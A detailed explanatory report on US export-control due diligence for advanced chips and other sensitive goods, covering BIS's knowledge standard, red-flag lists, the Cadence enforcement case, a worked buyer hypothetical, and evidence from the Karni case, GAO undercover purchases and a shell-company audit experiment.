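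To qualify for this protection, a safe harbour, a seller would have had to comply with the ordinary licence requirements, check the parties against BIS's lists, resolve every red flag and send BIS a written report before shipping. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree that the seller had resolved the red flags, ask for more information, take more time or send an "is informed" notice. If BIS agreed, it would not later treat those red flags as knowledge, unless the seller actually knew of the problem or withheld facts. The seller could not apply for a licence for the same sale while BIS was considering the report.

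The proposal was also more specific than the current guidance about what counts as a good inquiry. A sudden change of delivery address would be a red flag, for example, but the seller could resolve it by establishing that a fire had damaged the original site. BIS would have expected a manufacturer of custom equipment to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods, because the manufacturer knows more about how its customers use the product.

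BIS received 18 comments on the plan, and its *Record of Comments* includes submissions from Boeing, Sun Microsystems and the Semiconductor Industry Association. According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2006), the most common objection was that the new definition was a real change, not a clarification. Commenters also complained that BIS had not explained why one was needed. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a government office that speaks for small businesses, asked for a study of the effect on them in *Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters* (2004). BIS had already estimated that up to 106 of the 149 firms that applied for knowledge-based licences in 2003 might be small, but it expected their extra costs to be minimal.

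The safe harbour was also unpopular, although it was meant to benefit exporters. Several commenters predicted that few firms, if any, would use it, because the process was long and complicated. Some thought that applying for a licence would be simpler and probably faster. The objection is persuasive, since a seller could have waited 45 days and then been told that BIS needed more time.

BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006 because it concluded the changes would neither clarify exporters' duties nor make the rules more effective. "High probability" therefore stayed in the definition, and sellers did not get the safe harbour. A company that investigates a red flag and decides in good faith that the sale is harmless still risks BIS disagreeing later.

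### Do BIS's warnings shift the burden to sellers?

In recent guidance BIS has relied heavily on the words "high probability" without changing the definition. In October 2024 it advised banks to screen customers against its lists, check some cross-border payments as they happen and look for red flags in past transactions. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* (2024) objects that the law forbids banks from taking part in a violation only if they do so knowingly. In the law firm's view, BIS has in effect turned this into a duty to look for violations. Banks often see a payment but not the goods, so they are badly placed to do that.

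BIS gave the chip industry similar warnings in May 2025. According to Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, one concerned certain advanced chips made in China. BIS believed that their designers or manufacturers had probably used American technology, so there was a "high probability" that someone had needed a BIS licence. A data centre could then violate General Prohibition Ten merely by using the chips. Hughes Hubbard advised that data centres seeking to comply would have to stop using them until either the supplier confirmed BIS authorisation or they obtained it themselves.

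This warning shifts much of the work of checking onto buyers. A data-centre operator who reads it learns nothing about its own supplier, but can no longer easily deny being aware of a high probability of a violation, so it has to find evidence that a licence existed. BIS would still have to prove a violation in any enforcement case. In its defence, BIS can fairly say that it has not changed the standard, and that an agency with better information than its industry ought to share it. If most chips of a certain type are the product of violations, that is relevant to anyone thinking of buying one.

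BIS also warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models had "the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in countries such as China. That is a much weaker claim than saying such a use is highly probable. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* accordingly separates two questions. The first is whether anyone will use the chips to train a model for a customer located or headquartered in China, which would be a red flag. The second is whether the seller knows that the model is for a forbidden use. But the firm also thought that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case, which would treat a failure to inquire as a substitute for knowledge.

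On the same day, BIS published new red flags for advanced chips, some of which are triggered by missing information. One is a cloud provider's failure to affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A seller usually has to ask the provider to find out that it won't affirm this. BIS has therefore left sellers of advanced chips much less room to rely on the customer's word, even though the general rule is still in the guidance.

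### Cadence Design Systems

Cadence, a company in San Jose, California, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The main customer in the case, Central South CAD Center (CSCC), had bought from Cadence's Chinese subsidiary since 2002. CSCC was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which China's Central Military Commission supervises.

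BIS put NUDT on the Entity List on 18 February 2015. The university had used American parts to build the TianHe supercomputers, which the US government believed were supporting work on nuclear explosives. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about the listing the same day. BIS did not add the name of Cadence's customer, CSCC, until June 2022, so for more than seven years a search for that name would have found nothing. Cadence could discover the link to NUDT only from what its staff knew about the customer.

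Some Cadence employees knew that the customer they called "CSCC" was linked to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). According to *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the head of sales in China told colleagues in May 2015 to use "CSCC" in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The Department of Justice found that a regional sales director who worked on the account gave a presentation in March 2016 saying that the US had "embargoed" NUDT. A few months later, according to BIS, a salesperson requested invitations to a training event for "3 customers from CSCC", and the subsidiary issued letters that named NUDT.

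Staff outside the sales team had evidence too. Technicians went to the NUDT campus to install and service the equipment, and one of them described the site as a "military based campus". The address in Cadence's customer database did not exist, but it closely resembled a real one on the campus. In April 2020 a credit manager looking into CSCC reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance executive suggested relying on CSCC's payment history instead. Cadence's subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of goods to the customer.

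Some employees in China also hid the connection from the compliance staff. In October 2019 one employee told another to recall a weekly email about customers and send a new version without the reference to the Chinese army. Staff on the account earned sales commissions, and the whole company had only one export control officer until 2019.

In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no forbidden user or use was involved. Hughes Hubbard's *140M US export controls enforcement action for reason to know* notes that the letter did not protect Cadence. A customer's assurance is weak evidence when the red flags are about who the customer is, and Cadence's own technicians could have answered that question.

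After BIS changed its rule on military users, Cadence's American lawyers began a more thorough review. They discovered the red flags in September 2020 and stopped sales to CSCC. By then, according to BIS, Cadence had made 56 illegal sales and loans to CSCC, worth about $45.3 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office counted at least 59 exports.

Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence had checked that Phytium was a separate legal company, although one employee called CSCC and Phytium "the same customer". General Prohibition Ten barred Cadence from transferring the software and designs to anyone, even a separate company, without authorisation, because they had already reached NUDT illegally and Cadence had reason to know it. Cadence transferred software and chip designs until February 2021 and stopped dealing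 with Phytium in March, about a week before BIS added Phytium to the Entity List.

BIS sent Cadence an "is informed" notice about CSCC in November 2021, more than a year after Cadence had stopped selling to it, so in this case the notice came too late to prevent any of those sales.

BIS brought 61 charges against Cadence. It based 57 on acting with knowledge of a violation and one on the attempt to transfer hardware to Phytium. The other three concerned software that Huawei and two other chip companies downloaded after BIS had listed them. BIS did not allege that Cadence knew about those downloads, which gaps in its systems had allowed.

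The civil penalty was $95.3 million. At the fixed maximum of $374,474 per violation, the penalty for 61 violations would have been about $22.8 million, so the limit based on transaction value made a large difference. The criminal penalties were $117.8 million, consisting of a $72.5 million fine and the forfeiture of $45.3 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid to the other, so the combined total was $140.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). That is about three times the value of the illegal exports. Cadence also agreed to three years' probation and two internal audits. Prosecutors set the fine 20 per cent below the maximum for Cadence's cooperation, but withheld full credit, partly because the company had not been proactive in arranging interviews with some staff in China.

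The evidence against the sales staff met almost any definition of knowledge. But BIS also accused Cadence of "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence", which is a lower standard than awareness of a high probability and close to the reasonable-person test that BIS withdrew in 2006. Because Cadence settled, the case did not establish whether that standard is enough. A seller with only the credit manager's information, that a customer had no public trace but usually paid in the end, still cannot be sure whether BIS would say that it knew.

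## What do the red-flag lists say, and what is each sign meant to catch?

In 2020, Cadence's credit manager could find no public trace of CSCC, but BIS's list of red flags did not then cover a missing online presence. The closest sign was a customer with little or no business background, which hardly fitted a firm that had bought from Cadence for 18 years. In May 2025, BIS published extra red flags for advanced chips, and two of them describe CSCC well: a company with almost no online presence, and an address similar to that of a listed party.

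Sellers of advanced chips work with two red-flag lists. The general list, in Supplement No. 3 to part 732 of the EAR, covers all kinds of exports, and a list from May 2025 covers only advanced chips.

### The general list

BIS numbers its general signs roughly in the order it added them. The table instead sorts all 29 entries on the list in January 2026 by what they test, with BIS's numbers in brackets.

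| What the sign tests | The 12 original signs | Signs added from 2013 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Reluctant to explain the end use (1); little or no business background (4); evasive about whether the product will stay in the country (12) | Advertised an ability to make advanced chips before October 2022 (15); supplies supercomputer companies in Group D:5 or Macau (17); plans to make supercomputers or restricted chips (18) |
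| Fit between product and buyer | Product does not suit the buyer's business (2) or the country's technical level (3); buyer does not know how the product performs but still wants it (6) | Spare parts for far more military equipment than the country has (13); buyer denies making advanced chips but orders items used for little else (16); older chip factory orders advanced tools (20); factory has a physical connection to one that makes advanced chips (27) |
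| Payment and service | Cash for a very expensive item (5); refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance (7) | Request to service an item with a doubtful licence history (22), or one that someone has upgraded since its export (23) |
| Routing and delivery | Vague dates or out-of-the-way destinations (8); freight forwarder as final destination (9); abnormal route (10); packaging that does not suit the journey (11) | Possible reexport of military items to Group D:5 (14) |
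| Ownership and control | None | Uncertain final owner (21); managers in common with an Entity List firm (24); order for an item designed for a firm now on the Entity List (25); AI training for a customer with a foreign parent (28); part-owner on a BIS list (29) |
| Whether US rules cover the item | None | Large chips with high-bandwidth memory (19); foreign-made chip tools that contain a chip (26) |

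A front company buys for someone who could not buy openly. It often has no trading history and no convincing account of what it will do with the goods, so the red flags about customers cover their background and their willingness to answer questions. Honest buyers can show the same signs, since a start-up also has no trading history and a manufacturer may refuse to describe a new product to a seller that also supplies its competitors.

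BIS's two examples of poor fit are the bakery's lasers and chipmaking equipment for a country without an electronics industry. In both cases the buyer seems to have no use for the product, so someone else may be the real user. BIS also mentions 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts, which suggests the equipment is going to a different country. But the country without an electronics industry might be opening its first chip factory, and the wrong voltage might be a clerk's mistake. A buyer who does not understand the product may be a purchasing agent ordering for engineers who do.

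Paying cash for an expensive machine and declining installation are both red flags, because buyers usually want credit and usually want the maker to install the machine. Paying cash avoids a lender's questions, and declining installation keeps the seller's technicians from seeing the site. Cadence's technicians, for example, recognised a military campus as soon as they worked on one. Either sign can also be innocent, since the buyer may simply have enough cash or its own engineers.

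Signs about routing and delivery can reveal that goods will travel further than the paperwork shows. For example, a customer might want heavy packing for a sea voyage when the declared destination is a two-hour drive away. A buyer who gives a freight forwarder's address for delivery may want to hide the next stop from the seller, or may have no loading dock. Odd routes are also common in ordinary trade because freight companies combine cargoes and avoid congested ports.

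None of the 12 original signs concerns who owns the customer. A seller could check all 12 and still supply a weapons maker's subsidiary whose office, order and credit record looked normal.

The European Commission's 2019 recommendation on compliance programmes for dual-use trade contains a similar list, with many of the same signs about end users, shipping and payment. The main difference is that it also includes signs about the exporter's own product, which none of the original American signs cover. Under the recommendation, an exporter should be more careful if its product is still under development, outperforms what established competitors sell, or has attracted a request for unusual modifications. These signs are useful because a seller can check them without relying on the customer.

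### How the list grew

In April 2013 BIS added two signs to the 12 already on the American list. They cover military parts, which the government was moving from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Control List. The seller has to compare the order with what the destination country owns. If a country has two aircraft of one type and a customer there orders enough parts to service a hundred, most of them are probably going elsewhere.

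The list first covered chips in October 2023, when BIS added five signs. One concerns what a customer published on its website before 7 October 2022, the date of the first broad American controls on advanced chips. After that date a Chinese chipmaker had a reason to stop advertising its most advanced production, so its older marketing may be more accurate. But it may also be out of date or never have been true, since young companies often advertise abilities they only hope to have.

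Another of the five is for foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In the same month, BIS placed 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips on the Entity List. Foundries needed a licence to send such chips to them or to anyone acting for them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A foundry sees the design but may not know who is behind the order, so this red flag uses physical features of the product. It applies when a customer headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau orders a chip for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use.

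The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of its production process by the chip's area. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 400 square millimetres has about 40 billion, which is below the limit. Since this method tends to overestimate, the foundry can stop there. A chip of 800 square millimetres comes to 80 billion, so the foundry would use its design software to get a better count. If several small chips will share a package, the foundry adds up the counts for the ones it makes. A product over the limit isn't necessarily for AI, because some network equipment also combines large chips with this kind of memory.

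In December 2024 BIS added eight more signs, by the count of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Most concern the ways in which a chip factory or a listed company could disguise an order:

- **Technology mismatch.** A factory that makes older chips orders a machine designed for advanced ones. It may be planning to make advanced chips, or the supplier may have stopped selling the simpler machine.
- **Connected buildings.** A factory for older chips has a bridge or tunnel to a building where the company makes advanced ones. The company could order equipment for the first building and use it for work in the second. The bridge may only be there for staff.
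- **Uncertain final owner.** A distributor with no factory orders equipment that the supplier normally customises for its user. The distributor cannot be the user, so the supplier does not know who is. It may simply be buying for a regular client.
- **Overlapping staff.** A new customer has the same senior managers or leading engineers as a company on the Entity List, and wants what that company used to buy. The listed company may have started again under another name, or its engineers may have left for other jobs.
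- **Inherited orders.** A new customer asks for an item that the supplier designed for a company now on the Entity List. Cadence faced this situation when Phytium took over CSCC's contracts, about four years before BIS published the sign.

The newer signs require more expertise and research from the seller. A sales clerk can notice that a customer wants to pay cash, but it takes an engineer to see that a machine is too advanced for a factory, and someone has to research where else a customer's managers work. Some of the newer signs also have little to do with the customer's honesty. Under entry 26, certain foreign-made chipmaking tools raise a red flag if they contain even one integrated circuit, as nearly every modern machine does. This flag is meant to make the seller assume that American rules cover the tool until the seller has shown that they don't.

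The sign about connected buildings also works more like a rule than a clue, because no explanation from the customer can resolve it. Even if the supplier proves that only staff use the bridge, BIS treats the two buildings as one facility until it has issued an advisory opinion that the factory's production technology is not advanced. This is clearer than asking suppliers to judge how a company uses a bridge, but it fits poorly in guidance that is not supposed to change the regulations.

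### What happened to entries 28 and 29

BIS added entry 28 in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control-list category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that the entry was meant for cloud providers in the United States that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company. Once the provider hands over the weights, the subsidiary can quickly send them to its parent. The provider therefore had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and a plan to run it only on American servers would have been a good answer.

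The rule of 19 November 2026 that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also amended part 732 and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed category 4E091. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that BIS also deleted entry 28. The deletion makes little practical difference, because the entry applied only to models in the removed category.

Entry 29 is still on the list but has no force for now, because it belongs to the suspended rule on companies owned by listed parties. BIS modelled that rule on the Treasury's "50 percent rule" for sanctions, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains. The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so if one Entity List company owns 30 per cent of a customer and another owns 20 per cent, the customer is under the same restrictions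 as its owners. Entry 29 therefore requires the seller to find out how large a listed owner's stake is. A 5 per cent stake would not be a problem if the customer had no other listed owners.

The suspension followed an agreement between the United States and China. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the two countries' trade truce. The entry's status therefore depends on trade diplomacy, although the reason for worrying about a listed owner hasn't changed. According to the law firm Blank Rome, BIS has meanwhile cautioned exporters to assess red flags when they deal with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company.

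If BIS made no other change to the list in November, 27 of the 29 entries were in force in early December 2026. Ownership checks for advanced chips no longer depend on entry 29, because the November rule requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Group D:5 or Macau.

### The 11 signs for advanced chips

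BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 signs in response to diversion schemes BIS had identified. The signs apply to customers inside the United States as well as abroad, because a smuggler can buy chips from an American distributor and then export them.

| Sign | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips received before October 2022 | A company that someone set up to evade the controls | A company that took up AI after that date |
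| Some received before October 2022, but many more since | An established company that has begun to buy for others | Growing demand for AI |
| A home address, and too many chips for personal use | A buyer who is hiding where the chips will go | A founder who registered the company at home |
| Little or no online presence, or English and foreign-language websites that differ | A front company, or one with a different story for foreign suppliers | A new company or a poor translation |
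| Unknown installation address, or unknown headquarters of the customer or its parent | A forbidden destination or a Chinese parent | A site still under negotiation, or investors who want privacy |
| Recipient in an unrelated business, such as a mail centre | Someone who will pass the chips on | An agent who handles customs for the real buyer |
| Same or similar address as a party on a US restricted-party list | A listed company under another name | Unrelated tenants of one office tower |
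| End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | No real business at the address | A small company that collects its post there |
| Purchaser's address in a country for which the chips need a licence | An unlicensed export | A buyer that has a licence |
| Data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Chips that are going somewhere else | A building that is still under construction |
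| Cloud provider does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Remote use by Chinese companies | A provider that sells through resellers and does not know its final users |

BIS chose October 2022 because its controls on advanced chips began then, and a smuggling network would not have needed a front company before that. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and started a worldwide rush to buy the same chips. The two signs about purchase history therefore apply to a large share of honest buyers. A company shows the first sign if it is new to advanced chips, and the second if it used to buy a few and now buys many. Only a customer whose purchases have stayed fairly steady since before the controls shows neither sign.

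The sign about power and cooling is more informative. A front company can quickly copy a website, but AI servers need a grid connection, heavy cooling equipment and space, which an engineer can inspect. If a data centre has enough electricity for 500 chips and orders 2,000, the seller can ask where the other 1,500 will run. The sign is less useful when a data centre has not been built yet, and new data centres often order chips long before they open.

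BIS also recommends seven steps for checking new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, a set of mostly allied countries. The seller should find out when the customer was incorporated, who ultimately owns it, and whether the order suits its business. It should warn the customer that the chips need a licence for certain destinations. It should obtain a signed certificate naming the end user and stating that the chips will not be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS considers it good practice to verify this with a visit or an independent auditor.

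The last step is to apply additional scrutiny to any data centre that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers, because it could give Chinese companies remote access to enough chips to train AI models. Too little power can also attract suspicion, because it suggests that the chips will be moved elsewhere. Many ordinary commercial data centres exceed 10 megawatts, so sellers can use the figure to decide which ones to check more closely, but not to judge whether an operator is honest.

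BIS suggests asking cloud providers for another written assurance, that they are not giving access to advanced chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. This assurance is narrower than the red flag about a provider's users, which is not limited to training. For example, a provider that rents chips to a Chinese retailer only to run a finished model could truthfully sign the assurance, but it could not confirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. A seller that collects only the suggested assurance still has to resolve the red flag.

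### A new company orders 2,000 chips

Suppose that in December 2026 a company in the Philippines orders 250 servers containing 2,000 advanced chips from an American server maker. The founders registered the company in March 2026 at the address of a Manila law office. Its website is a single page. It wants the servers sent to a freight forwarder's warehouse and has declined the maker's installation service. It plans to rent out the computing power but has not named any customers. A holding company in Singapore owns it, and the server maker doesn't know who owns the holding company.

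The Philippines is not among the countries for which these chips need a licence by destination. For a site in Malaysia, one of five countries that BIS added in November 2026, the server maker would need a licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent turned out to have its headquarters in the United States. In that case it would only have to meet reporting requirements. For the Philippine site, the need for a licence depends on who is behind the company and who will use the chips. Many red flags bear on that:

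| What the server maker sees | Red flag | What would resolve it | What could stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month-old company with no record of buying chips | No purchases before October 2022; little business background | Business licence, founders' careers, proof of where the money came from | Whether the founders are acting for someone else |
| Law-office address and one-page website | End user without its own premises; little online presence | Lease, payroll, a visit to the real office | Little, if the office and staff are real |
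| Holding company with unknown owners | Unknown headquarters of the ultimate parent | Share registers at every level up to the final owners | Whether a named shareholder holds the shares for someone else |
| Delivery to a forwarder's warehouse | Freight forwarder as final destination; unknown installation address | Address of the data centre and delivery straight to it | Where the servers will be in a year |
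| No evidence of a working data centre | No confirmation of power, cooling or space | Grid contract, cooling plans, an independent inspection | Whether an unfinished building will open on time |
| Installation service declined | Refusal of routine installation | Name of a qualified contractor, then a check of serial numbers on site | Whether the servers will stay after the check |
| No named customers | No confirmation that users are not headquartered in China | Signed contracts and the corporate parents of each customer | Who will rent the chips later |

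None of these signs is damning alone, and a real start-up could show every one of them. Founders often use their lawyer's address, and a company whose building is unfinished needs somewhere to store servers. The missing purchase history, the thin website and the lack of an office are all explained by the company being nine months old, so the server maker would be wrong to count them as three separate pieces of evidence against it.

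Power is a good first check. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 2,000 chips need 3 megawatts. A 1-megawatt contract would support fewer than 700 chips, and the company would have to account for the rest. A 3-megawatt contract would resolve the red flag about infrastructure and put the site well below the 10 megawatts at which BIS advises extra scrutiny.

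The November 2026 rule has a much lower threshold. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. It would take 750 such chips to reach that threshold, and they would draw just over 1 megawatt. A server maker that relied on the 10-megawatt figure could therefore supply a data centre without the licence that the newer rule requires.

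Suppose the company replies with a 3-megawatt grid contract, signed agreements with local banks, and share registers that trace its ownership to a Philippine telephone company, and an inspector confirms that the building is ready. The server maker has then resolved the red flags and can ship without a licence.

If the share registers show a parent company in Shenzhen instead, the server maker needs a licence, even if every customer is a Philippine bank. It also needs one if the owners are Philippine but a Chinese AI company has agreed to rent 800 of the chips (12.8 million TPP). If a Chinese company will rent only 100, the red flag about cloud users still applies, but the November threshold does not. The server maker would then have to find out whether that customer's work has any link to weapons or military intelligence.

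A partial answer would be the hardest to judge. The holding company might turn out to belong to an investment fund that has a good reputation but will not name its investors. Many honest funds keep this private, but the server maker still could not tell where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the grid contract and bank agreements would not show this. The server maker should then either give up the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

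A buyer that passes every check can still take on new customers later. If it agrees in 2027 to rent 800 chips to a Chinese company, the November rule requires the data centre's operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get a licence. The server maker may not hear about the new customer until the operator asks for repairs or an upgrade. If the server maker then has reason to doubt that the operator got the licence, it must resolve that doubt before doing the work.

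## How did sellers perform when tested before AI chips were controlled?

In practice, a seller may do far less than the server maker in that example. The United States only began to control advanced AI chips in October 2022, so the best evidence on how sellers behave comes from other goods and services.

### The Karni case: 200 spark gaps for one hospital

In the summer of 2003 a broker in New Jersey ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from PerkinElmer, a manufacturer in Massachusetts. These small high-speed switches produce the electrical pulses in hospital machines that break up kidney stones, and they can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Customers most commonly ordered five or six, according to Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005). The stated end user was Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto, South Africa, but the magazine found that the hospital had never bought anything from the trader behind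 the order and didn't get its first kidney-stone machine until November 2004.

The trader, Asher Karni, ran an electronics business in Cape Town and was buying for Humayun Khan, whose firm in Islamabad supplied Pakistan's military. Exporting the spark gaps to Pakistan required a US licence, which officials would almost certainly have refused, but US rules did not prohibit sales to South Africa.

Karni had first tried PerkinElmer's sales agent in France. According to FRONTLINE/World, a public television programme that investigated the case, the agent wrote to ask for the end user's name and address, a detailed end use and an assurance that the parts would stay in South Africa. Karni declined to continue. Five days later Khan asked Karni to try another source, and Karni agreed. The agent's routine questions had stopped only that agent's own sale. Karni ordered through the New Jersey broker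 instead, so PerkinElmer's customer was American.

Accounts differ on who noticed the new order. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005), an anonymous source told federal agents about it in July 2003, and the agents then approached PerkinElmer. John Roush, a PerkinElmer executive, told Congress in 2009 that the company had alerted BIS's enforcement office after its own screening turned up several red flags. Two of these were that the quantity did not fit the stated medical purpose in that part of the world and that the order lacked proper export documents, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Commercial Sales of Military Technologies* (2012).

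The Justice Department's sequence of events is more likely to be right, because its account dates from two years after the events and the government's original complaint against Karni referred repeatedly to an anonymous source in South Africa. PerkinElmer's staff may still have noticed the quantity on their own. Seema Gahlaut, an export-control researcher at the University of Georgia, told Mother Jones that without the tip there was a "fifty-fifty" chance that nobody would have discovered Karni's deals.

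PerkinElmer disabled the first 66 spark gaps, and agents tracked them through Cape Town and the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. The broker had described them on the shipping documents as electrical equipment for the Soweto hospital, according to Fox News' *Arrest Ties Pakistan to Nuke Black Market*. A call to the hospital would probably have shown that this was false. Karni pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 36 months in prison.

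Karni's smaller orders did get through. In March 2003, four months before the tip, Karni bought one export-controlled oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring electrical signals, from a firm in New York State. The firm sent it to Cape Town, and Karni sent it on to Pakistan without a licence. The buyer and route were the same as in the spark-gap deal, but an order for a single instrument looks normal. Quantity was the most obvious warning sign in the Karni case, and a more patient buyer could have avoided it by splitting the order.

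### GAO's undercover purchases

GAO tested American sellers between May 2008 and June 2009. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Military And Dual-Use Technology* that investigators incorporated a front company, built it a website, rented commercial mailboxes and invented names for its staff. They then contacted manufacturers and distributors of sensitive goods, mostly by email or through the sellers' websites.

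All 12 sellers agreed to supply the investigators, who completed ten purchases and borrowed two encrypted military radios from a distributor for free. They did not buy the remaining item, an oscilloscope, because it cost more than $7,500, but its distributor confirmed it would have sold them one without any verification. Seven of the 12 cases involved dual-use goods, including a triggered spark gap, a gyro chip that can steer missiles and an accelerometer suitable for smart bombs. The other five involved military equipment.

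Many of the sellers did make some checks:

| Item | What the seller did | How the investigators passed |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered spark gap | Required a form giving the customer's name and end use | A false name and a valid credit card |
| Accelerometer | Took a certificate promising research use and no export | They signed it |
| Gyro chip | Warned that export restrictions applied, and took an end-user agreement | They signed a false one |
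| Body armour | Asked for military identification | They made a fake on a computer |
| Night-vision scope | Sold only to the military, police and approved dealers | The seller approved the front company as a dealer |
| Infra-red flag patches | Advertised a check of military identification | The seller never asked for it |
| F-16 engine computer | Took a driving licence and end-user agreement, and searched public records | Nothing in the records looked suspicious |

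The body-armour seller noticed that the shipping and billing addresses were different, so it called the credit-card company. The seller went ahead with the sale after the company confirmed that the card was valid, but a valid card shows only that the seller will be paid.

The most careful seller was Nicholas Fitton, who ran a one-person surplus business in Georgia and sold the engine computer for $570. Fitton told the hearing that he had looked at satellite images of the buyer's addresses, saved the buyer's IP addresses and asked a police officer to check the name for warrants. He also drew the sale out for over four months, hoping that a criminal would get nervous and give up. Each of these checks could expose a careless criminal, but this buyer was an invented person with no arrest record, and the investigators behind the purchase were willing to wait.

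PerkinElmer was also among the sellers. Representative Edward Markey said GAO had bought an item from it that could be useful to a nuclear weapons programme. The item was probably the spark gap, which cost $735. The spark gap's manufacturer also quoted the investigators a price for up to 100 more, although an actual order for 100 might have led to questions.

GAO's success in buying from all 12 sellers is weaker evidence of poor compliance with export law than it appears. The sales were legal because the goods were going to an address inside the United States. A domestic seller had no duty to investigate the buyer unless it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer meant to export the goods. The manufacturer of an inclinometer, a sensor that measures angles, told the investigators that it had seen none of BIS's red flags in their order, and Kutz accepted this. GAO had designed the front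 company to look ordinary. It also chose the items because foreign governments and terrorists wanted them, so the 12 sellers were not a random sample. No seller received a more suspicious version of the same order, so the test could not show whether a red flag would have changed the outcome.

The test shows that a false buyer can show a seller very few warning signs. Whether the seller notices them matters because officials are unlikely to catch the goods later. The investigators mailed dummy versions of several items, including the gyro chip and the accelerometer, to a country known as a stopover for smuggled goods. The parcels left without inspection, and enforcement officials told GAO that they could not search every package.

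Several sellers relied on signed promises, which did not stop the investigators. Kutz told the hearing that prosecutors can later use such certificates to show what a buyer knew and intended. Sellers' suspicions have sometimes led to arrests. Thomas Madigan, who led BIS's enforcement office, described a case that began with a tip from industry and ended with the arrest of suspects boarding a flight to Beijing with ten controlled thermal cameras in their luggage. Nobody can calculate a success rate from cases like this, because there is no count of the similar orders that sellers filled without suspicion.

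### Global Shell Games: do sellers react to a suspicious customer?

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports an experiment that includes the comparison GAO's test lacked. The experiment concerns firms that set up companies for customers. International anti-money-laundering rules require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, which in practice depends on the firm asking the customer for proof of identity.

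The three political scientists invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In each email, the consultant requested a confidential company and asked what documents the customer would need to provide. The researchers randomly varied the rest of the message, so differences in the replies can be attributed to the wording. Some emails came from a low-risk customer and served as the placebo. Others came from someone who seemed to pose a corruption risk, such as a consultant on government procurement from a very corrupt country, or from someone with possible links to terrorism.

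Of the firms that replied, 22 per cent asked for no identity documents. About another 26 per cent asked for documents but not for certified copies, which the researchers counted as partial compliance.

The firms reacted weakly to risk, and partly in the wrong direction:

- **Corruption.** Firms were less likely to answer the risky customer. But those that did answer were also less likely to demand certified identification than firms answering the placebo.
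- **Terrorism.** Firms replied less often and made fewer offers of anonymous companies. They also asked for identity documents less often, and one offered anonymity for an extra $25.
- **Reminders of the rules.** Telling firms what the rules required made them no more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties.
- **Extra money.** When the customer offered to pay more to avoid the rules, far fewer firms asked for certified identification.

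The firms' main defence was therefore not to reply, which stops a customer from getting a company from that firm. But the next firm the customer contacts won't know about the ignored request, just as the New Jersey broker may not have known about Karni's exchange with the French agent. The lack of a reply is also hard to interpret, because many firms may simply have ignored foreign customers.

The researchers' "Dodgy Shopping Count" is the average number of firms a customer must approach to get an offer that requires no identification. It is one divided by the share of approaches that produce such an offer, so a share of 5 per cent gives a count of 20. In the first round the count was about 11 worldwide, more than 25 in offshore financial centres and around 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. Even where most firms ignore or refuse a customer, the customer may be able to find a willing one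 in an afternoon of emailing.

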